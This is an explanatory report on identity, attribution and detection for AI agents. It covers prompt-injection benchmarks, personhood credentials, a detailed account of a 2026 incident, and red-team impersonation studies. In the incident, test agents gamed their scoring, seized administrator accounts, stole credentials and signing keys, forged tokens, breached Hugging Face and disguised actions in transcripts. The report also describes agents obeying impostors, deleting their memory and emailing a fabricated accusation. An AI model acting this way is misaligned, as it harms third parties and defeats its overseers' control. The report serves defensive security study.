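Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran agents through two standard sets of prompt-injection tests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, with and without AgentCap:

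| Tests and model | Successful attacks, without → with | User tasks completed under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |

These are large reductions, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had read the descriptions of the users' tasks before writing the policies, whereas a company often can't predict what staff will ask an agent to do. The attacks came from existing test sets, so nobody had designed them to get past AgentCap. Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o aimed only to make the agent write something false, which a checkpoint in front of its tools can't prevent. Others exploited values or sources that the policy didn't cover. AgentCap also blocked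 some legitimate work. With no attack under way, GPT-5.4's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks was 7.2 percentage points lower with AgentCap than without it.

### Whom to blame

A pure capability works for whoever holds it, as a bearer token does. If A1 leaks one, anyone who gets it can send the repository a valid request with no name attached. If the request does damage, investigators can see which right someone used but not who used it.

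Supporters of capabilities have acknowledged this problem. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (Miller, Donnelley and Karp, 2007) argues that a system has to limit damage in advance and respond to it afterwards. A wiki, for example, lets strangers edit pages but not the page history. If someone vandalises a page, the editors can restore it and block that person, but they need to know who made the change to block the right person.

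Their protocol, Horton, adds this information to a capability system. Suppose A1 wants to share its access to the repository with a subagent. If A1 passed on its own capability, the repository would attribute the subagent's actions to A1. Under Horton, A1 instead asks the repository to create a separate capability and seal it so that only the subagent can open it. The repository records the subagent's requests under the subagent's own name and can revoke the subagent's access without revoking A1's.

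AgentCap combines rights and names more directly, because each token identifies the agent and session for which the engine issued it. The system also keeps a trust score for each agent, which requires the agent to have a lasting identity. The score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused request or other anomaly, so three in a row reduce it to 0.274. When the score is below 0.3, the system revokes all the agent's tokens and isolates it.

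Another reply still relies on identity but reduces the authority that comes with it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) extends Thakker's rule for an agent and its user to the whole chain of people and agents for whom an agent is acting, so that the agent has only the rights they all share. Under that rule, Anthropic's incident-response agent couldn't have got another agent to write a fix, because it had no right to write code itself. The rule is less useful against the bug report because the report's author isn't in the chain, so A1 keeps every right it shares with Ana.

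The confused deputy problem shows that a service shouldn't grant a request simply because it comes from a known agent with the necessary permission. It doesn't rule out using identity to record who acted or to cut off one agent. Horton and AgentCap show that a system can do both while granting only narrow rights.

### Letting humans prove they are human

Someone who wants to impersonate a supplier has no reason to register an agent honestly. One response is to stop identifying agents and instead let people prove that they are people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to do this without revealing who each person is. The method relied on AI systems at the time being unable to pass as people offline or break the best available cryptography.

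The system works as follows:

1. A person enrols with an issuer. This could be a government that offers one credential to everyone with a tax number. The issuer checks that the person hasn't already received one and keeps as little information as possible.
2. The person stores the credential on a device, such as a phone.
3. When the person joins an online forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid credential that nobody has yet used there. The forum sees neither the credential nor the person's name.
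4. The forum knows the person by a pseudonym that applies only to that forum. Another service would have a different pseudonym and couldn't match the two, even with the issuer's help.

If a forum bans someone, that person can't use the same credential to open another account there. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that none has too much power. A person who enrolled with four issuers could open at most four accounts at a forum that accepted all of them and allowed one account per credential. This would restrict Sybil attacks without a central register of names.

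The main weakness is that the credential proves a person enrolled but can't show whether a person is using the account now. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could open a verified account and hand it to an agent. They expect "authentication farms" to appear if a service lets people use a credential without limit, with people passing the check and then turning the accounts over to AI. Account limits and regular renewal would make this harder on a large scale, but they wouldn't stop one willing person from lending an account to one agent.

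A personhood credential would not have helped Ana's employer against the fraud either. Ana could have proved she was a person when she signed in, and an agent using her session afterwards could still have approved the new bank details. The repository could require a fresh proof for each approval, but the company also needs to know that the person is Ana, and a personhood credential deliberately hides its holder's identity.

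Relying on such credentials would also shut out people who couldn't get one. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues. Useful agents would be shut out too, unless they could show they were working for someone.

Adler and colleagues therefore propose linking agents to their users' personhood credentials. An online marketplace could check that an agent acts for a real person without learning who that person is. It could also detect when several agents bidding against each other in an auction belong to the same person. Adler and colleagues expect a fuller system for verifying agents to be necessary when a service needs to know exactly whom an agent represents. They see personhood credentials as an addition to agent identity.

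One reply to the objection that malicious agents won't register is that people with trustworthy agents have a reason to identify them. As more do so, unidentified agents look more suspicious, even if registration is voluntary.

However, verifiable identities work only if developers benefit from identifying their agents. Anthropic warns that developers will have a reason to hide their agents if the companies that handle web traffic use identification to block agents or charge them by default. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows how strong that incentive can be.

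Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar effect inside companies. When security systems block useful agents that lack approved credentials, employees move them to channels that nobody monitors. In a survey they cite, organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents but monitored or secured only 47.1% of them on average.

A website therefore can't identify malicious agents by their lack of credentials, at least while many honest agents also have none. The objection is weaker inside a company, where the repository can refuse every program it doesn't recognise. An unregistered agent would have to use someone else's credential to get in.

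## Shared and stolen credentials in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used other people's credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The problem had started in May with a credential that OpenAI gave to many agents at once. By mid-July, agents had obtained administrator accounts, users' tokens and the keys that both companies used to sign tokens.

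The agents behind the break-in were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents had tasks impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat and sought data at Hugging Face that might reveal how the scoring worked.

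OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research and published the same day, is based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the investigators' account. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. Nobody has rerun the incident with a separate identity for each agent, so any claim about what such identities would have changed is an inference.

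### One credential for many agents

OpenAI meant most agents in its research environment to work in isolation, and many had no internet access. They still had to install software, so OpenAI ran a package server, which stores software for download, and gave many agents the same credential for it. On May 12, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. According to OpenAI's technical report, the shared credential let them do this without exploiting a security flaw.

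The server could confirm that the writer of a note held a valid credential, but not which agent wrote it. With separate credentials, the log would probably have shown who wrote and who read each note, and OpenAI could have cut off the first few writers. Agents could still have left notes because their permissions allowed it. Wijk and colleagues understand that the server software, Artifactory, isn't designed to keep its users' activity apart. To prevent the notes, OpenAI would have had to restrict where agents could write, which it could also have done with the shared credential.

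### Administrator accounts

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a flaw in how the server renewed tokens and used the shared credential to obtain an administrator's credential. Within 25 minutes, they had created two administrator accounts. Over the next eight days, agents used this access to take control of the server software and passed credentials to each other through the notes.

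Separate credentials would not have fixed the flaw, since an agent could presumably have exploited it with its own credential. The log might then have shown which agent exploited it first. But once the agents could create accounts under invented names, disabling that agent's original credential would not have ended their access.

On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert when something in the research environment scanned the network for reachable services. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Better attribution might not have changed that decision, because the responders already knew which evaluation was responsible. But they might have been more willing to act if they could have cut off only the scanning agents and let the rest of the run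 continue.

The agents' traffic made the server unavailable late on July 4. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorized account and other signs that someone had administrator access. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then rebuilt the server, stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads and blocked the route the agents had used. It restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

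### A message board with no authentication

OpenAI had removed the shared credential, but the server still accepted some requests without any credential. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent used such requests on July 8 to start a new message board, with messages written in folder names. The server's log no longer showed even that the writers held a valid credential. Giving each agent its own identity would have helped only if the server had also refused anonymous requests.

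OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them joined the main message board. By the end of July 13 they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents chose their own names on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that a name usually belonged to one agent throughout, but nothing enforced this. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action it hadn't intended. A different agent worried that someone might do the same on purpose.

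In response, one of the coordinating agents published a public key and announced that future orders to go ahead would need a signature. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys, and the board held 429 signed messages. No authority had checked who owned the keys, so a signature showed only that a message came from whoever had first posted the key. One agent also appears to have acted on a signed order without verifying the signature.

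The agent that introduced these signatures was helping to direct an attack on OpenAI's package server, so authentication may have made the agents better at unauthorized work.

### Human users' accounts at Hugging Face

The agents also collected credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. In May, agents found tokens belonging to six Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository. On July 9, agents found a customer's login for a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and used the account to store stolen credentials and attack files.

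The largest find came on July 10, when an agent discovered the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the site, then posted the credentials on the message board. Wijk and colleagues describe the same discovery but mention only two working credentials, and neither report explains the difference.

Agents then used these accounts to request access to restricted datasets. One agent chose a particular stolen token because the account behind it looked more established, which made approval more likely. Some dataset owners approved agents' requests. They probably believed they were dealing with the accounts' real users, since OpenAI saw no sign that the agents had managed to open accounts of their own.

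In a log based on accounts, all of this would appear under the accounts of the people whose tokens the agents used. Separate agent identities at OpenAI would not have changed that, because Hugging Face would still have received a valid user's token and would have had to recognise the agent by its behaviour.

Proof of possession would probably have made more difference, because the agents could not have used the tokens they found unless the users had also exposed their keys. It would have protected the human users' identities without requiring anyone to identify the agents.

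### Service credentials and signing keys

On July 11, agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal some of their credentials. The first leaked at 04:38 UTC, and the stolen credentials were on the message board by 05:04. Any agent that read the board could then act as a Hugging Face service. Even if OpenAI had immediately revoked the first agent's access, other agents would have had copies of the credentials.

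Hugging Face also had shared credentials. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) retells the company's timeline and describes a single stored secret that contained 136 production keys. An internal connector used a shared credential that gave administrator rights across the environment. If each service had used a separate, narrow credential, a theft might have exposed one service instead of many.

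The agents also stole a key to Hugging Face's VPN, its private network. They used it to enrol machines 181 times, each time with a random name and a new internet address. The names distinguished the machines but did not show who controlled them. If Hugging Face had blocked one name, the agents could have enrolled under another until the company revoked the key.

The agents then forged tokens. On July 12, one used signing material stolen from Hugging Face to make a token and download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. On July 13, agents stole the key that OpenAI's package server used to sign its tokens. They used it to make an administrator token, which the server accepted.

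Separate identities don't protect against a stolen signing key, because services verify an identity by checking the issuer's signature. Someone who has the signing key of Ana's company can create a token for Ana, A1, A2 or an employee who doesn't exist. Proof of possession doesn't help either, since the forger can bind the token to their own key.

Six days later, on July 19, agents running a different unreleased model found the stolen key material and code for forging tokens in the package server's storage. They used them to make a new administrator token without needing any account that earlier agents had created. Removing those accounts would not have stopped them, but replacing the signing key would have made the forged tokens invalid.

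### Matching the two companies' evidence

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but didn't name an operator. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data.

On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual identity-related calls by the package server's roles. A role is a set of permissions that a service uses, so the alert didn't identify an individual agent. The alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but at first they saw no connection with Hugging Face.

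They found the connection the next day through stolen credentials. The account at Organization 1 contained credentials belonging to Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server.

A signed ID naming OpenAI could have shortened this search if the agents had presented it. But they were trying to get past automated security checks and had little reason to identify themselves. A network gateway at OpenAI could have added the ID to outgoing requests, but the agents had found ways around OpenAI's network controls and sent much of their traffic through a hijacked program at another company.

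Hugging Face also couldn't easily tell how many agents it was dealing with. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They wrote of "the agent" in the singular, as did Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). OpenAI's transcripts later showed that there had been about 700 agents.

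Wijk and colleagues could often identify individual agents because they had those transcripts. Of 100 random messages from the board, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and linked another six to an agent but not to a recorded action. The tracing relied heavily on AI, and they estimate that the whole investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits. Separate credentials would probably have made the tracing faster.

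Transcripts can also be wrong. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained actions that an agent had disguised, although all the cases they found were small tests. A log on the package server would have provided a second record to check the transcripts against, but agents had administrator access to that server for part of the period and might have altered its log too.

### The shutdown

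OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on July 19, about five and a half hours after the alert. Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked the evaluation from running. By July 23 it had shut down the workloads that used the research model's family, except for one little-used version that it found and stopped on July 29.

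Separate identities might have let OpenAI revoke access more narrowly, but stopping a few agents would probably not have ended the attack. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at about the same time, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine. The agents that stopped included all eleven that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators. Activity fell sharply, but other agents still had the shared notes and credentials. They copied private source code from Hugging Face the next day and stole the package server's signing key.

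Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on July 13, and some of them noticed that their stolen credentials had stopped working. The company could revoke a credential without knowing which agent held it, but the credential's rightful owner would then have needed a new one.

### OpenAI's remedies

*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) blames the incident on poor isolation. OpenAI had separated the agents from each other but connected them all to one server with network access. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports a view among researchers that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

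OpenAI's plan centres on isolation, monitoring and faster shutdown, along with changes to how it trains models. High-risk agents must now run in isolated virtual machines, and OpenAI is closing most of their routes to the internet. It is also expanding automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it improved that monitor with hindsight. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the activity.

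The plan doesn't call for a separate identity for every agent, even though OpenAI recommends distinct identities to other companies. It includes tools for halting evaluations by workload type, agent type or evaluation task. For these tools, OpenAI will need reliable labels that agents can't change, but the labels don't have to distinguish between copies of the same agent.

In this incident, shutting down all agents of a given type was probably more useful than shutting down individual agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part in the attack.

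## Can distinct identities expose an agent using a human account?

The agents that used stolen tokens at Hugging Face looked like the tokens' owners in any log based on accounts. Ana's employer has an advantage that Hugging Face lacked, because it decides which agents its staff may run and how those agents log in.

Suppose the company gives A1 and A2 their own accounts and forbids agents to use anyone else's. Before this rule, an agent working under Ana's login was normal, so a security team that noticed it had no reason to act. Now it is a violation. Ana may have ignored the policy, an agent may have found a login it wasn't supposed to have, or an intruder may be running their own agent. The company can search its logs for agents under human logins and investigate any it finds.

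Few companies could do this yet. In the survey for Aembit's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), 43% of organisations ran agents on shared service accounts, 31% let them operate under human identities, and 68% couldn't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. In the same survey, 36% gave agents dedicated identities, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* An employer can hardly forbid agents to use human logins if the agents have no other way to work.

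The rule also doesn't detect anything by itself. SC Media's *Your AI agent can't be authenticated by a password reset email* points out that an agent that logs in as a person leaves the same records as a person. The company needs other evidence that an agent is behind the login, and some of that evidence is useful only if agents have separate identities.

### Where a login comes from

A2 runs on a server that nobody uses to read email or approve payments. If the login server records a login as "ana" from that machine, software almost certainly made it. The company finds such logins by comparing the source of each login to a human account with a list of the machines that host agents. A certificate that identifies the machine is better evidence than a network address, because several machines can share an address.

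This check depends on separate identities. If the company let A2 use Ana's login, A2 would set off the alarm every time it worked.

A missing agent token can also be a sign that an agent is using a human account. The company can send its agents' requests through a gateway that identifies the machine each request came from. If a request from A2's machine carries Ana's session and no token naming A2, the gateway can refuse it and raise an alert. Without separate agent identities, there would be no such token to check for. The company can also compare the agent's records with the repository's afterwards. If A2's harness recorded a change to the supplier list at 10:02:19 and the repository recorded the same change under "ana", then A2 used her account.

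### Logins that need a person's hardware key

A hardware security key is a small device, or a chip built into a phone or laptop, that holds private keys and never releases them. Ana's device logs her in by signing a random challenge from the login server, much as A1 proves its identity to the repository. Before signing, it waits for her to touch it, and may also require a PIN. The signature also covers a record of the touch and the address of the site requesting the login, which her browser supplies. The server checks that the address is its own, so it rejects a signature relayed from a fake login page.

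An agent that has found Ana's password can't complete this login, because it can't touch the device. If the company still accepts passwords from some staff, a login to Ana's account without her key is a warning sign.

Hardware keys protect human accounts whether or not agents have their own accounts. But an agent that works overnight under Ana's login has to log in while she is asleep and can't use her key. The company would have to make an exception to the key requirement, and an intruder could use the same exception. Giving A2 its own account removes the need for that exception.

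Many people use passkeys that a password manager copies between their devices. These offer less protection than hardware keys because software that controls Ana's computer may be able to trigger them. The company can restrict logins to hardware keys whose make it can verify at registration.

### What happens during a session

Other signals, such as simultaneous sessions, come from what an account does after login and work even if agents have no separate identities. If Ana's account is in use on her office laptop while another session in her name changes files from a data centre, she probably isn't controlling both. But people leave sessions open on phones and second computers, so an overlap alone is weak evidence.

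Another sign is the pace of activity. Zohaib Ahmed, chief executive of Resemble AI, says in Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human* (2026) that an agent using an employee's credentials looks like a very busy person in most logs. But people don't read 400 emails in two minutes at 3am or accept a meeting invitation a second after it arrives. On the morning of the fraud, "ana" changed the invoice parser and opened the supplier list one second later. That suggests software, or two parties working at once, but it doesn't show which agent was involved.

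Agents' tools leave traces too. Ahmed would first check the log of OAuth consents, which lists the applications staff have connected to their email and calendars, for broad access that only one person has approved. Ahmed would then check who has created personal access keys and which machines send traffic to AI vendors without a business reason. Ahmed expects location and internet addresses to lose their value as signals within six months, because visitors can easily disguise them. That is a bigger problem for a public website than for a company that assigns the addresses on its own network.

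The company can also plant decoy credentials, which are fake logins or keys that open nothing, in places where no legitimate task requires anyone to look. Any attempt to use one raises an alarm. If the company puts a different decoy on each agent's machine, the alarm also shows which machine the credential came from, even if the agent was posing as a person. Decoys won't expose an agent that uses only the real login Ana gave it.

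Unusual activity can lead responders to the right place without identifying an agent, as OpenAI's alert in July 2026 did. But the activity may not reveal much about intent. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ says an outsider's agent might behave much like a company's own agent pushing against its limits. Baker would look at what happened before and after the attempted access and whether the resources fit the agent's role.

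### Rare agents and false alarms

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if agents under human logins are rare. Suppose the company has 10,000 sessions a day under human accounts, and agents are behind 20 of them. Let *p* be the proportion of sessions that are agents, *c* the proportion of agents the detector catches, and *f* the proportion of human sessions it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are right is

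pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Here *p* is 0.002. The table compares a detector based on behaviour with a rule that flags human logins from machines that host agents. The rates are invented for illustration, and both methods catch 95% of the agents.

| | Behavioural detector | Login-origin rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agents caught, out of 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Human sessions wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.01% |
| False alarms a day | about 100 | about 1 |
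| Total alerts a day | about 119 | about 20 |
| Alerts that are right | 16% | 95% |

The security team would investigate about six sessions for every agent it found using the behavioural detector, while nearly every alert from the rule would be worth investigating.

The 95% figure depends on people almost never logging in from the machines that host agents. If ten administrators a day did so under their own names to fix something, the rule would produce about 30 alerts a day, and only 63% of them would be correct. The company could avoid this by giving administrators separate accounts for that work and excluding those accounts from the rule.

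It also depends on nearly all the agents running on machines the company has listed. If ten of the 20 ran on employees' laptops, the rule would catch only nine or ten agents. About 90% of its alerts would still be right, so the security team could easily fail to notice that the rule was missing half the agents.

A complete list of agents is hard to keep. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports the survey finding in its title. Another survey, described in the Alliance's *Enterprises are in time to trust phase*, found that only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents.

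### Recognising agents by their behaviour

A behavioural detector could find agents on unlisted machines, and researchers have built some that do much better than the invented example above, at least on test websites. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran 1,000 trials for each of seven browsing agents, including OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. The agents booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum, and the researchers compared their behaviour with 546 sessions by 56 students.

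The agents' pointers jumped straight to the place they clicked, while the students' moved continuously across the screen. Some agents pasted whole passages, and others typed with gaps of only a few milliseconds between keys. A classifier using this behaviour distinguished the seven agents and the students with an F1 score of 0.9994. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of each group's members that a classifier finds with the share of its labels that are right. Features of the browser and computer, such as fonts and screen size, gave a score of only 0.82, partly because different agents on the same Mac looked identical.

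These scores don't show that the detector would work on 10,000 sessions a day. Wang and colleagues tested it on a fifth of their data, which would be about 109 human sessions. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about one error in a sample that small, so the test can't establish a rate anywhere near 0.01%. The detector's behavioural score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a kind of task it hadn't seen in training, though adding the browser data brought it back above 0.93.

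Detection also takes time. The behavioural score kept improving for about three minutes, or one minute when it included browser data, but in the repository's log, the supplier's bank details changed eight seconds after the first entry.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, identified visitors by technical details rather than behaviour. They recorded 1,383 visits to test sites by six agents, older automation tools and people. A classifier that used only internet addresses identified the visitor correctly 59.6% of the time. Adding details of the encrypted connection and the browser raised this to 99.3%. Several agents offered "stealth" modes, which often made them easier to detect because the disguise was inconsistent. But all the human visits came from two Linux computers, so the test included little of the variety in a real workforce.

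In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined network details, timing and behaviour on their own site to distinguish six agents from people and conventional crawlers with 100% accuracy. After only three requests, the F1 score was just over 0.6.

Many existing detectors do worse because they can only classify a visitor as a human or a bot. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four detectors of this type and tested them on 1,025 sessions by an agent using Claude. Three of the detectors each classified 30% to 39% of the sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, their detectors caught every agent session, including those that replayed recordings of real people's cursor movements.

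But the agents were detectable because the software they used to control the browser didn't produce the stream of small signals that a physical mouse does. Choudhary and colleagues didn't test agents that send input in other ways, so the perfect score applies only to agents that use this kind of software.

In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) found that an agent built to imitate human behaviour got past published detectors, although the timing between its actions could still help to expose it.

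Timing can even reveal which model an agent uses. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tracked 14 models on Wikipedia and Amazon and identified them with F1 scores of up to 0.96. Random delays made the classifier much less accurate, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its performance. It performed poorly when the same models ran in a different harness, and it was only modestly better than chance at recognising models it had not been trained on. A company using this method would have to keep collecting examples as agents changed. Hostile websites could also use it to choose attacks that suit a visitor's model.

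*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent outside the laboratory that passed itself off as a desktop browser. It also reports that a campaign to test stolen passwords at one marketplace disguised 414,210 visits as AI agent traffic. A website that treats declared agents more leniently than unknown bots gives attackers a reason to claim to be agents.

All these methods are for visitors to web pages. A1 mostly sends requests directly to the repository, without a mouse or a page to scroll, so the repository could judge it only by the timing and content of those requests. The login-origin rule works the same way whether an agent uses web pages or sends requests directly.

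### CAPTCHAs

Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software, to keep programs out. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) reported that people solved 93.3% of its modern puzzles and that every agent tested solved far fewer. By December, according to *COGNITION* (2025), models could cheaply and reliably solve puzzles based on selecting objects or matching simple grids, but they still failed at counting dice and matching rotated images.

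Current models pass CAPTCHAs. Two of the agents in Fayolle and colleagues' tests got through every defence on the test sites, including CAPTCHAs. Biometric Update's *AI agents change the identity security question* describes a video of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completing all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a game based on CAPTCHAs.

Even a CAPTCHA that no model could solve would do little to protect Ana's employer, because Ana could solve it when she logged in and an agent could then use her session. TechTarget's *Behavioral biometrics* instead recommends monitoring behaviour throughout the session, so that the system can detect if a visitor stops behaving like a person.

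### Agents in the user's own browser

Browser assistants are the hardest case for the login-origin rule, because the person and the agent use the same machine. Fayolle and colleagues found that local agents share their user's internet address, and that an extension such as Claude for Chrome can inherit the browser's cookies. If Ana logs in with her hardware key and then asks the assistant to do something, the assistant's requests come from her laptop in a session she opened herself, so nothing about the login is suspicious.

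The company could forbid such assistants, but some staff would probably use them anyway. If it permits them under human logins, it has to exempt them from the rule, and an assistant that does something Ana never asked for will look like permitted use. It would be better to give the assistant a separate browser profile, signed in to its own account, or a delegation token that names it. The company can require this on its own systems, but outside websites can't require it on theirs, as Amazon found with Perplexity.

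Stolen session cookies cause a similar problem. After Ana logs in, the repository gives her browser a cookie so she doesn't have to touch her key for every page. An ordinary cookie is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can continue her session from another machine without her key. The company can limit the damage by ending sessions sooner. It can also bind each session to a private key in the laptop's security chip, which makes a copied cookie useless elsewhere. But an agent on the laptop doesn't need to copy anything, because it can send its requests through Ana's browser.

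Ana may also deliberately help the agent. If A2 needs her login to finish the month's invoices, she might touch the key for it and go back to her own work. The signature proves that someone touched the device, but not that they read what they were approving.

The company should require a new touch of the security key for each sensitive action and show the details on a separate device, such as Ana's phone. The 10:03:40 approval of the new bank details would then have failed unless someone had confirmed it with her key. If Ana had confirmed it without reading the details, the money would still have gone to the fraudster, but the company would have known that the approval involved her key and not just her session.

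### Watching employees

A behavioural detector has to record everyone to find a few agents. In the example above, it would monitor 9,980 human sessions a day to catch 19 of the 20 agent sessions. It would also flag about 100 employees' sessions, and someone might examine what those employees had been doing. It could flag the same people repeatedly. For example, someone who dictates text or navigates by keyboard may produce few of the mouse movements that the detector uses to identify humans.

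The data is sensitive even if it contains no names. Kang and colleagues cite research on 150,000 users in which people lost 78–85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a browsing session because their habits were distinctive. A system that learns how Ana types and scrolls to detect an agent could also recognise her where she expected to be anonymous, or measure how hard she works.

Checking where logins come from is much less intrusive than monitoring behaviour, since login servers usually record this already. A company that gives its agents separate identities can start with that check and hardware keys, and monitor behaviour only on systems where a mistake would do serious harm, such as the one that holds suppliers' bank details.

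## How do agent identities fare when red teams attempt impersonation?

Red teams study what happens when someone poses as Ana, as A2 or as the supplier's agent to get something they shouldn't have. This is more hostile than an agent working under Ana's login, which may be doing exactly what she asked.

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, list 19 goals that an attacker may have, and group impersonation with intercepting and altering messages. For testing an identity system, it is more useful to sort the attempts by what they target, because a defence that protects one target may do nothing for another:

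| Target | Fail | Pass | Control that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's judgement | A1 obeys a stranger who claims to be Ana | A1 can do only what the real sender may order | An identity check on each message, outside the model |
| The naming layer | A2 deals with an impostor that uses B1's name | A2 finds that the impostor's key isn't B1's | Signed Agent Cards and a list of accepted signers |
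| The credential | The repository accepts a copied token or a repeated request | The repository rejects both | Proof of possession, one-time values and short expiry |
| The issuer | An outsider obtains a genuine credential in A2's name | The issuer refuses to sign | Attestation or vetting before issue |
| The overseer | A1 approves its own change with Ana's login | The repository rejects the approval | A fresh touch of Ana's hardware key |

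Most published tests target the agent's judgement, and in most of them the agents had no key or signature to check. These tests measure how well models recognise an impostor, but not how well cryptographic identities resist one.

### False claims of authority

In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that ran in OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a model to chat, email, files and a command line. One agent recognised an impostor using its owner's display name in a shared channel, but accepted the same name in a private one. It prepared a shutdown, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and let the impostor change its name and reassign administrative access.

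The impostor's permanent Discord ID was the same in both channels. But the agent wasn't required to check it, and in the private channel it relied on the display name and the tone of the conversation. The researchers suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's permanent instructions. This would probably help on Discord, but the model would still have to compare the IDs every time, and other services may not offer a stable ID. One researcher later used the same trick to get the agent to email its whole mailing list a fabricated accusation against a named person.

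A single success proves that a weakness exists but not how common it is. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, measured success rates for ten models working in teams of four agents, in fields such as finance and healthcare. In the impersonation test, they added a phrase to each request that attributed it to someone in authority, such as an administrator. Each model received 50 such requests in each of three arrangements. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the agents carried out the harmful action:

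| Model | A lead agent assigns the work | Agents take fixed turns | Agents choose who goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82 | 70 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 88 | 92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 98 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90 | 54 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 44 | 40 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 88 | 92 | 76 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 80 | 88 | 92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 92 | 94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78 | 86 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 | 94 | 92 |
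| Average | 78 | 80 | 82 |

Some of the lower figures reflect models failing to carry out the request rather than refusing it. When a lead agent assigned the work, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite never refused, and the attack failed in 56% of cases only because the model tried and could not complete the request.

The false claim of authority may not have made much difference either, since these models would apparently carry out many harmful requests from anyone. In a separate test with different requests and no such claim, malicious instructions added to the user's request succeeded 81% of the time under a lead agent, slightly more often than impersonation did.

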